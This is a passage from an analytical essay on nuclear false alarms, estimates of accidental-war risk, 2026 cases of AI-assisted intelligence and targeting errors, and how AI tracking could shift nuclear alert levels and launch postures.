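The number of conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold in six years. Some researchers treated these conferences as false alarms and concluded that accidental war was becoming more likely. Marsh disagreed and attributed the rise to more sensitive NORAD sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs' criteria for convening a conference. She counted a false alarm only if the system labelled a harmless event a threat and officers convened a threat assessment conference before anyone had confirmed the warning. The first definition gives 255 false alarms in 1983, and Marsh's gives none.

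The number of threat assessment conferences, in the last column, moved the other way. From 1977 to 1980, there were six, compared with 340 display conferences on possible threats, or about 1.8 for every hundred. At that rate, the 659 display conferences of the next three years should have led to about twelve threat assessment conferences, but there were none. If the events were independent, the probability of that happening by chance would be roughly 1 in 100,000, so chance alone is not a plausible explanation.

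New rules are the most likely explanation. According to NORAD talking points in the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs redefined the conferences after the June alarms, and Strategic Air Command was no longer to move its forces until NORAD reported at least medium confidence or the sensors' direct data showed an attack. NORAD also added a display that let its staff see for the first time what it was sending to the other posts. Marsh writes that by 1985, a NORAD commander who got no confirmation from the sensor site would probably stop and look for a fault before calling in senior officers. If NORAD had introduced AI in 1981, people could have credited the AI with ending serious false alarms or blamed it for the rise in minor ones.

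### Two alarms in Moscow

The best-known false alarm happened on September 26, 1983, during the Soviet war scare. Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a warning centre near Moscow, received multiple launch warnings (UPI, 2019). Petrov judged them false. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust, and that Petrov doubted an attack would begin with so few missiles.

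The other came in January 1995, when relations were good. Russian radars detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that at first looked like a submarine-launched Trident missile. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, 2013) consider Petrov's alarm roughly equivalent to an American threat assessment conference that went no further, and the rocket roughly equivalent to a missile attack conference. The rocket is the only case they know of in which a warning system led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider an immediate nuclear response.

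The rocket was real, like the Kuril missiles, so better software for detecting launches would not have helped much. Software that could recognize a research rocket from its trajectory might have helped.

### Estimating the risk of a mistaken launch

Barrett and colleagues used the American counts to estimate how often a false alarm might lead to nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works back through the events that could cause it. In the model, a false alarm when relations are calm leads to war only if it reaches the level of a threat assessment conference, officers promote it to a missile attack conference, and the leader decides to launch. In a crisis, an alarm from the lowest level may also lead to war if nobody can resolve it in time. The tree also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that resembles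 a missile attack, but this contributes little to the total risk.

The model treats false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive at random, independently of each other and at a constant average rate. If the rate is *x* per year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

1 − e^(−*xt*)

The model multiplies the rate of alarms by the probability of each further step to get the rate of mistaken launches. With one serious alarm a year, a 3% chance of promotion and a one-in-three chance that the leader then launches, the rate is 1 × 0.03 × 0.33, or about 0.01 per year, which means roughly a 1% chance of war each year.

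For the crisis route, the probability that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is

e^(−*w*/*y*)

where *w* is the time available for a decision and *y* is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. The model's central value for *y* is 3.5 minutes. Its most likely value for American decision time, if one type of sensor is enough to act on, is about 20 minutes for a land-based missile and 3.25 minutes for a submarine-launched one. Officers would then fail to resolve about 0.3% of alarms about land-based missiles in time, but about 40% of alarms about submarine-launched ones. If AI halved the time needed to resolve an alarm, the second figure would fall to about 16%. This is perhaps the best quantitative argument for AI in missile warning, and it requires officers to use the speed for checking.

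Barrett and colleagues' median estimate is a 0.9% chance of nuclear war from a false alarm each year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%. They put more weight on the ranges than on any single figure, which is reasonable because the estimates assume that Russian warning works much like American warning and that alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 still held in 2013. The estimated chance that a leader launches in calm times is based on a single case, the Norwegian rocket. The estimates also treat alarms as independent, but the three alarms of 1980 all came from one chip. Faulty AI software installed at several command posts could cause similar clusters.

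In the model, cutting the rate of false alarms reduces the risk of war by a smaller proportion, because Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance of promotion from the number of serious alarms that have passed without being promoted. After 30 such alarms the average estimate is 1 in 32, or about 3%, and after 15 it is 1 in 17, or about 6%. The second estimate is higher only because there is less evidence. Officers' behaviour plays no part in this, though officers might have reasons to take rarer alarms more seriously.

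### The record since 1983

The public series on false alarms ends in 1983. Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD has chosen not to release false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so the lack of later entries is not evidence that false alarms stopped. Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst and former missile officer, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts.

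Most publications since then cover history and rules. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) added documents on the alarms of the late 1970s. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (July 2026), Peter Hayes published a redacted missile-warning instruction that US Strategic Command had issued in 2011 and released to his institute in 2018. According to the instruction, the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated", though operators can trade off the number of false reports against how well the system detects real events. Commanders facing short-range missiles in a regional war accept more false reports in return for speed, but warning of an attack on the United States has to be unambiguous.

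A 2011 rulebook cannot show how often the system fails in 2026. Hayes also notes in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) that quantitative data on the performance of American nuclear command and control remain classified, and that assessing the reliability of AI would require measures beyond those in US Strategic Command's 2020 testing instruction. Outsiders therefore do not know whether false alarms are more or less common than in 1983. A current figure would at least provide a baseline for judging later systems that use more AI.

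### Why fewer false alarms may not be enough

How far an officer should believe an alarm depends on how often false ones occur and on how likely an attack was in the first place. In an invented example, the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. The probability that an alarm is real is then

(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001) ≈ 9%

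If better software cuts false alarms to 1 day in 100,000, the last term becomes 0.00001 and the probability that an alarm is real rises to about 50%. An officer then has good reason to take the improved system's alarms more seriously, but is also more likely to believe the false ones that remain.

The effect of fewer false alarms on the risk of a mistaken launch depends on how leaders respond to alarms. If their chance of launching is proportional to the probability that the alarm is real, a tenfold cut in false alarms reduces mistaken launches by only about 45%. If they would launch only when an attack seemed at least 30% likely, they would never launch by mistake under the old system but would do so about once in 270 years under the improved one.

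More believable warnings also have a benefit. In his memo to Carter about the June 1980 alarm, Defense Secretary Harold Brown was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. The calculation therefore does not justify keeping bad software, but it does mean that a military that improves its software should also demand stronger confirmation before acting, roughly as the Joint Chiefs did in 1980.

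A crisis has a similar but larger effect on belief. If the daily chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the original system is about 91% likely to be real. American procedures once reflected this. *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett et al., 2013) quotes Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence could supply one of the two, so a single false sensor reading would be enough to justify high confidence. An error by an intelligence analyst or an AI tool could increase the danger. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack.

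### Counting alarms and how far they go

The useful measure is how many false alarms reach senior commanders, which is the total multiplied by the share that officers escalate. If a warning system produces 200 false alarms a year and officers escalate 1% of them to a threat assessment conference, senior commanders face two a year. If AI cuts the total to 50 but officers trust the system more and escalate 6%, senior commanders face three.

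| | AI effects that would lower it | AI effects that would raise it | Other causes of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of false alarms | Software recognizes sunlight, falling debris and faulty sensors | Software misreads launches unlike its training data, or an adversary deceives it | Missile tests, space launches, new sensors, new recording rules |
| Share that move up | Officers get a second sensor's data sooner and can see why the software raised the alarm | Officers over-trust the software, or one program processes both sensors' data and makes the same error twice | International tension, conference rules, recent false alarms |

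A fall in false alarms is an improvement only if the system still detects real launches. Operators can always reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but it will then miss more missiles. Foreign missile tests and space launches provide a way to check, because an improved system should detect at least as many of them while raising fewer false alarms.

It is hard to predict what share of false alarms officers will take seriously, because that depends on what the errors look like. In November 1979, the president's command aircraft took off in response to a test scenario designed to look like a real attack. In June 1980, warning displays showed random numbers of missiles that did not resemble an attack, and officers dismissed them within minutes. AI warning software would be trained on simulated attacks, so its errors may look more like the 1979 false alarm than those of 1980.

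Officers caught both errors by checking the satellite and radar data directly. A program that merges all the sensor data into one picture could usually save them time, but if it replaced the separate displays, it would remove the check that worked in both years. If NORAD or its counterparts ever publish counts again, they should include equipment and software errors, how far each alarm went, and whether officers still believed it when they passed it on.

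## Errors in AI-assisted intelligence and targeting

A false intelligence report can bring two nuclear-armed states into conflict without any missile alarm. If a commander wrongly believes a rival's ship is carrying weapons parts and sends troops to seize it, the rival may shoot back. Both governments would then be in a crisis, when they are most likely to believe a false warning of attack.

American intelligence staffs already use AI heavily, so their mistakes are better evidence about its effects than anything yet available from missile warning. The public evidence is still thin. It comes mainly from two cases in 2026, and the US government has not published a full account of either.

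### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo in the Middle East as components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship. CNN first reported this on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The episode was a near miss, meaning an error that started military preparations but was caught before it caused harm.

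All four of CNN's anonymous sources described plans to intercept the ship. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said military planes were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Some retellings attribute the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

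Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarizes CNN's reporting, gives the fullest description of how the analyst used AI. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like conventional intelligence.

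CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so that distinction may matter less than it seems. The wording of the analyst's question is also unknown.

It is also unclear why officials rechecked the report shortly before the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding the error, but it seems to have misread CNN, which described that analyst as the report's author. The reason for the recheck affects how worrying the incident is. If officials recheck the intelligence before every boarding, a safeguard worked, though late, but if one person happened to be suspicious, the same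 mistake could get through next time.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), published two weeks later, discusses the case at length but mentions no official inquiry. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes two analysts in the state-run Global Times but no government official. One of the analysts, Shen Yi of Fudan University, wanted the two countries to set up ways to keep technical failures from growing into security crises.

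### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to press reports, the strike killed between 150 and 175 people, including at least 123 children. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but the case is useful here because much more has come out about what went wrong than in near misses between nuclear powers.

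The best-supported cause is outdated data. American records listed the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had become a school years earlier. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the military's official targeting database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

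The role of AI is less clear. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges data and supports decisions, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Military Times cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of the target coordinates. These reports do not establish that the software recommended the school. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified this target.

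Accounts of who was to blame for the strike on an Iranian school have shifted. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to the newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The article's headline mentions only AI. The two accounts are compatible because overreliance on AI is also a human error.

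The Pentagon's investigation of the Iran school strike began in March, and lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them in September. By then, according to Keating, Palantir had changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

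### Where automation bias enters

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong output, or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. In the ship case, which Keating calls a textbook case of automation bias, people acted on a wrong output. If Maven did recommend the school, Minab would be an example of overlooking a problem, since nothing on the screen would have shown a reviewer that the building had changed.

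The label fits the analyst in the ship case better than it fits the commanders. The analyst passed on the cargo identification knowing it came from a chatbot. The commanders apparently did not know AI was involved until officials looked into the report. They trusted what seemed an ordinary report from their own intelligence staff, as they would have before AI. Shanahan had worried about this kind of hidden AI use. Training commanders to be sceptical of AI does little good if nobody tells them where it was used.

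Combining sources may have made the error harder to see. Analysts traditionally guard against mistakes by checking a claim against several independent sources, much as missile warning officers compare satellite data with radar. The chatbot drew on public information and signals intelligence, so its answer could appear to be supported by two kinds of evidence. But the chatbot introduced the error when it combined them, so a reader would have had to check each source separately to find it.

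Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. But she thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on. Researchers at Wharton found that people who use chatbots spend less and less time checking the results, according to Defense One (2026).

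Knowing that a system makes errors may not prevent automation bias. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. Pressure to strike quickly could also lead people who do not trust the software to approve its recommendations, so approval of bad recommendations does not prove automation bias. To distinguish the two causes, investigators would need to know how long each reviewer had, what information they could see, and whether they approved equally weak recommendations from human colleagues.

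AI might also have prevented the strike on Minab. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a human. Such a check might well have flagged the school. The strike is therefore a reason to avoid running fast targeting software on old data and to use AI to keep the data current.

### The same errors before AI

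American intelligence made mistakes like these long before chatbots.

| Case | What was wrong | AI involved | Forces moved against a nuclear-armed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Yinhe*, 1993 | Officials believed a Chinese ship was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran | No | Yes |
| Al-Shifa, Sudan, 1998 | Weak evidence linked a medicine factory to nerve gas | No | No |
| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | Databases had the embassy at its old address | No | Not knowingly |
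| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons | No | No |
| Minab, 2026 | A target database listed a school as a naval facility | Yes, but its role is disputed | No |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | Yes | Yes |

The *Yinhe* affair closely resembles the 2026 incident. American ships and aircraft followed the vessel for weeks, until inspectors in a Saudi port found none of the suspected chemicals. The affair ended without fighting, which is a reason for some caution about the claim that the 2026 incident almost started a war. The Belgrade bombing resembles Minab. American bombers aiming for a Yugoslav arms agency hit the Chinese embassy, partly because nobody had corrected the records, and killed three Chinese journalists.

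In the other two cases, people believed weak evidence, and software played no part. President Clinton ordered a cruise missile strike on the Al-Shifa factory largely because of a soil sample, and the government never convincingly showed that the plant had made anything for nerve gas. Before the invasion of Iraq, American agencies relied heavily on false claims about mobile weapons laboratories from a defector known as Curveball, whom their own officers had not been able to question properly.

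One AI-assisted error cannot show that errors have become more common. How strongly it suggests that AI makes reports less reliable depends on how widely analysts use AI. Suppose they use it for half of all reports that could start a military operation, and one such report turns out to be false. The probability that this report involved AI is 2/3 if AI doubles the chance of error and 1/3 if AI halves it. If the report did involve AI, the likelihood ratio is 2, and an observer who began with even odds on the two cases should now think it 67% likely that AI makes reports less reliable.

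If analysts instead use AI for 90% of these reports, the two probabilities become 95% and 82%, the ratio falls to about 1.16, and the observer's estimate should rise only from 50% to 54%. When nearly every report involves AI, most false reports will too, whether or not AI helps.

Press interest weakens the evidence further, because a chatbot's mistake is more newsworthy than an ordinary analyst's. If errors involving AI are three times as likely to become public as other errors, the ratio in the half-and-half example drops from 2 to about 1.4. The ship incident shows clearly that an AI error can go uncaught until aircraft are in the air, but it is weak evidence that AI has made such errors more frequent.

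### What to count

A useful count of these errors needs a narrow definition. It could include an event if AI produced or shaped a factual claim in an intelligence report, commanders moved forces against a nuclear-armed state because of the report, and the claim later proved wrong. The 2026 ship incident meets this definition, but Minab does not. The *Yinhe* belongs in a parallel count of errors made without AI. In most such errors, the agency would eventually withdraw its report, which should leave a record. But the count should also include operations that went ahead and found nothing, because otherwise it would miss the worst failures.

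One AI error of this kind is known, but there may have been more. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. It is not clear whether any of them involved a nuclear-armed state or caused forces to move.

Analysts would also need to divide the count by the total number of AI-assisted reports, right or wrong, that led to similar force movements. They would then compare this error rate with the rate for reports written without AI. The comparison is fair only between reports of similar difficulty.

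A lower error rate would not show that AI makes conflict less likely, because AI can also increase the number of reports. In a hypothetical case, 100 reports a year lead to force movements and 4% of them are wrong, so there are four dangerous errors. If AI halves the error rate to 2% but lets the same staff produce 300 such reports, there are six. The total number of errors matters more for the risk of war than the error rate, which is the right measure of the software's quality.

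Records of errors would be more useful if they noted when someone caught each one: before the report circulated, after it circulated but before forces moved, or after they moved. If AI is making intelligence safer, staff should catch more errors at the first stage, perhaps with AI tools of their own. If people are checking less, more errors should go unnoticed until forces are moving, as the one about the ship did. A rise in withdrawn reports could mean either more errors or more careful checking, since embarrassment over the ship might lead officials to look harder and find mistakes they used to miss. Rechecking a random sample of reports each year would show which had increased.

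No public source provides these numbers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, covers military uses, but its entries come from the press. One is The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), about AI in the Iran campaign. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also sorts news articles into incidents and hazards. Its entry *Deployment of AI-Powered Autonomous Vessels to Track Chinese Ghost Fleets* (2026) covers a case with possible geopolitical risks but no reported harm, so in principle the monitor could include near misses. Neither collection can include errors that stay secret, and neither counts the total number of times AI was used, which is needed to calculate an error rate.

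Better data would have to come from inside the military. As a first step, every intelligence report could carry a label stating where the author used AI, which would also have warned the commanders in the ship case. Consistent labeling would be difficult now because different parts of the American military and intelligence agencies use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output, as Schuler notes from CNN's reporting. Reporting rules would also need to cover errors caught before they cause harm. In 2017 Congress required the Pentagon to report on civilian deaths each year, but a rule like that would cover Minab and not a boarding that officials cancel in time.

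Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, who receive some protection from penalties for describing their own mistakes. Similar protection might bring more intelligence errors to light, because an analyst who has circulated a false report has reason to keep quiet. The Pentagon could keep the details classified and still publish four yearly totals: how many AI-assisted reports led to force movements, how many of those reports proved wrong, and the same two figures for reports written without AI.

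## Alert levels, launch postures and fear of being found

A government that fears a surprise attack can order bomber crews to their aircraft within the hour, adopt a policy of launching on warning, or spend ten years building submarines. Fear of a rival's AI could prompt any of these decisions, but each leaves different evidence. Alert level is how ready forces are to act and how fast they can do it. Launch posture is the standing plan for when they would fire and on whose authority. Force changes, the slowest response, add or move weapons and bases so that enough of a state's arsenal would survive an attack.

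| | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary alert changes | Leaders' statements, bombers on satellite images, submarines leaving port | Orders to missile crews, submarine positions, whether warheads are on board | Hours to weeks |
| Launch posture | Doctrine texts, drills, warning satellites and radars | The launch plans themselves, and who may give the order if the leaders are dead | Years |
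| Force changes | Silos, submarines, new bases, annual warhead estimates | Which missiles carry warheads, which launchers are decoys, why the government decided to build | Years to decades |

Construction is much easier to see than readiness. From space, a closed silo looks the same whether its missile could fire in a minute or needs a week of repairs. Commercial satellites can show a submarine leaving port, but not why it left. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, note that British missile submarine patrols reportedly lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s and 150 to 200 days in recent years. Patrols grew longer because late refits left fewer submarines available, but an analyst counting days at sea could have mistaken the change for a rise in readiness.

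### The number of warheads on high alert

Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high operational alert in January 2026, all of them on ballistic missiles. Nearly all belonged to Russia and the United States. Britain and France had smaller numbers, and China and India may have begun to keep a few on high alert occasionally. The estimate has barely changed from SIPRI's two previous yearbooks, which gave about 2,100.

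A larger change would be hard to interpret because the total depends on estimates of how many warheads each type of missile carries and how many submarines are at sea. American land-based missiles carry about 400 warheads and Russian ones about 892. If all of these count as being on alert, the other 800 to 900 must be on submarines. New evidence that one Russian missile carries more warheads than analysts had thought would raise the total, even if Russia had changed nothing.

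The wider count of deployed warheads, meaning those on missiles or at bases with operational forces, also rose in a year, from 3,912 to 4,012. Russia accounts for 78 of the extra 100, India for 12 and China for 10. The Russian increase came largely from a reassessment, and Kristensen and Korda consider the Indian and Chinese figures considerably uncertain.

The estimates have also lost their best check, the New START declarations of how many long-range launchers and warheads Russia and the United States had deployed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped supplying data, and the United States then withheld its own. The obligation to declare ended when the treaty expired three years later. Each of the 400 American Minuteman missiles now carries one warhead, and about 400 more warheads for them are in storage. If the United States starts loading those, which Kristensen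 and Korda consider possible now that the treaty has expired, outsiders will learn of it later and less precisely than they would have from the declarations. The end of the treaty, rather than AI, would be the obvious explanation for such a change.

Kristensen and Korda do not connect the alert estimate with AI. They think AI clearly now contributes to developing and operating many nuclear command systems, but they do not cover it in detail because they assume it mainly supports maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring.

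### Alert changes in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented movement of nuclear forces in this period is Russia's dispersal of its long-range bombers. Before 2025 Russia had about 67 at two main bases. In 2025 commercial satellite images showed that it had spread significant numbers of them across three other airfields. Ukrainian drones damaged several that year, leaving about 60.

The bombers' dispersal fits what pessimists about AI expect of states that fear being found, but AI need not be the cause. Bombers parked at known airfields are easy to find without AI, and a war in which drones attack airfields is reason enough to move them. Kristensen and Korda do not mention AI in connection with the dispersal. The dispersal also does not show a higher alert level, because aircraft that move to avoid drones need not have nuclear weapons loaded.

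In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Kristensen and Korda report that both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) mentions the strikes while warning that weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear sites and provoke retaliation. Its wording is unclear on whether AI helped India choose its targets, so the strikes are evidence that such attacks happen, but not that AI causes them.

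In August 2025 President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to remarks by former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev during a quarrel on social media. He did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear missiles, and outsiders could not check whether they had moved.

China's changes are more gradual. For at least five years its missile forces have held drills that the US Department of Defense calls "combat readiness duty" and "high alert duty", in which some units stay at heightened readiness. Kristensen and Korda think small sections of China's new silo fields may take part.

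None of these cases points to AI as the cause. Stronger evidence would be a country dispersing its launchers soon after a rival shows that it can track them, when the two are not fighting and no treaty has just lapsed.

Observers also need to know what an alert normally means in the country concerned. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russian deterrence relies more than Western deterrence on coercion, ambiguity and early escalation. AI tools built on one side's assumptions could therefore misread the other side's signals even when working as designed. The argument is conceptual, and Zatsepina makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. If the argument holds, observers would do better to compare Russian bomber movements with earlier Russian ones than with American practice.

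### Launch on warning in Russia, the United States and China

One missile with several warheads can destroy several silos and the missiles in them. Russia and the United States have argued for decades that they must keep their missiles on high alert to prevent this. Both countries want two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before launching.

Neither the United States nor Russia has recently changed its stated posture in a way that anyone attributes to AI. The United States did not carry out a nuclear posture review in 2025. According to Kristensen and Korda, Russia's November 2024 doctrine revision appeared to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons, probably because of the war in Ukraine. Those circumstances already included reliable information that ballistic missiles were heading for Russia.

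China's posture is changing more. For decades it kept warheads apart from missiles in peacetime, which ruled out a quick launch. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes a Chinese effort to achieve an "early warning counterstrike", a posture close to launch on warning in which China would launch its missiles after sensors detect an attack and before the enemy's warheads explode.

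The evidence covers each stage of a Chinese launch on warning. In 2024 and early 2025 China put two more warning satellites into orbit. Its infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the alert. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as they would need to do to empty their silos before an attack landed. The US Department of Defense thinks China has loaded missiles into more than 100 silos at three new fields.

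If the alert arrives four minutes into a missile's 30-minute flight, 26 minutes remain for radar confirmation, a decision and a retaliatory launch. If the missile is launched from a submarine and arrives in 15 minutes, an alert after four minutes leaves 11 minutes for the same steps.

Outsiders can confirm only parts of this. Korda (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to corroborate the figure of 100 loaded silos. The Pentagon may be relying on spies or intercepted messages. There is no public evidence that the missiles in the silos carry nuclear warheads. Corruption has also damaged the programme. The Department of Defense mentions malfunctioning silo lids, and China has dismissed two commanders of its missile force.

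American estimates of China's arsenal have often been too low. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a former head of US Strategic Command as saying that China had outpaced every US estimate. In 2020 the Pentagon expected a stockpile in the low 200s of warheads to double within ten years. By the end of 2024 it was in the low 600s, although production had slowed. A cautious estimate of Chinese readiness should therefore offer little reassurance.

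The Pentagon's account of China's nuclear forces does not mention AI. This is only weak evidence that AI plays no part, because the 2025 edition concentrates on new information. As Korda points out, it leaves out China's missile submarines, though China still has six. The timing is better evidence. Researchers discovered the silo fields in 2021, and the Pentagon has described the counterstrike strategy since 2022, so China must have made the main decisions before the recent surge in AI. Fear of accurate American missiles would explain those decisions without AI.

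Horowitz argues that AI could give leaders more time to decide by recognizing a launch sooner, but China's case also complicates this argument. Earlier recognition helps a country that already plans to launch on warning. If a country has always planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later, its leaders have hours or days to decide. Faster warning would let them launch on warning instead, and if they adopt that policy, they will have minutes. Better warning software could therefore shorten the decision time in Beijing even if it lengthens it in Washington.

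China says it would never use nuclear weapons first, a pledge it repeated in November 2025. Although launching against a real incoming attack would arguably keep that pledge, China would break it by mistake if it launched in response to a false alarm.

### How tracking could change a rival's behaviour

AI could change nuclear posture mainly by improving intelligence. Horowitz describes how drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods while software combines their images with other data fast enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. At sea, sensors could detect missile submarines as they pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme, set out to collect ocean data and train AI to track better than people do.

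Even after finding a mobile launcher, an attacker would struggle to destroy it because it can move before the missile arrives. If the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but the attacker would still need either many warheads or a way to redirect the missile in flight. Horowitz adds that underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and that watching even the known chokepoints would take an enormous number of sensors. Better AI cannot solve these problems without better batteries and electronics.

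The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at once. With a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and independent outcomes, the chance of destroying all 50 is

0.95^50 ≈ 8%

If the outcomes are independent, a 99% chance against each launcher gives about a 60% chance against all of them. But they may not be independent if one AI system tracks all the launchers. The system might find every launcher on most days and lose them all when someone jams or deceives it. In the extreme case, a 95% chance against each launcher is also a 95% chance against all of them.

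The owner of the launchers knows none of these percentages. It has to guess how good the rival's tracking is, and the rival has every reason to keep that secret. A government that thinks its missiles may no longer be safe has four main choices:

- disperse them, which a rival may mistake for preparation to attack;
- build more of them, which takes years and may lead the rival to do the same;
- shorten the time needed to launch, which leaves less time to discover a false alarm;
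- give more commanders authority to launch, which increases the number of people who could do so by mistake.

The ways a state can respond to better tracking of its nuclear forces differ in their effect on the risk of war. Dispersal and extra submarines make a first strike harder, so over several years they might restore the stability that better tracking had weakened. Shorter launch times and delegated authority also protect the missiles, but they make an accidental launch more likely. A state that speeds up its launch procedures is therefore more worrying than one that builds another submarine.

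Kristensen and Korda describe much the same process without AI. They think perhaps the most important motive for modernization in all nine nuclear states is to keep a secure second-strike force as rivals improve their weapons and defences. AI tracking would be one more such improvement, so its effect on modernization would be hard to isolate. Russia, China and India were already building or planning new missile submarines.

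China's silos show how ambiguous force changes can be. Silo locations are known, so a state that wanted to hide its missiles from AI surveillance would probably spend on mobile launchers, tunnels and decoys instead. But a state that had given up on hiding might well choose silos and plan to launch the missiles on warning of an attack. Spending on concealment would be a clearer sign that a state fears AI, especially if its military writers cited AI surveillance as the reason.

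Fear of AI could also affect nuclear posture even if AI isn't used to track nuclear forces. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. Governments that believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else have an incentive to attack a rival before the rival gets it. A state that expected such an attack might raise its alert level because it feared for its data centres, even if nobody could find its submarines.

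### Hiding with AI

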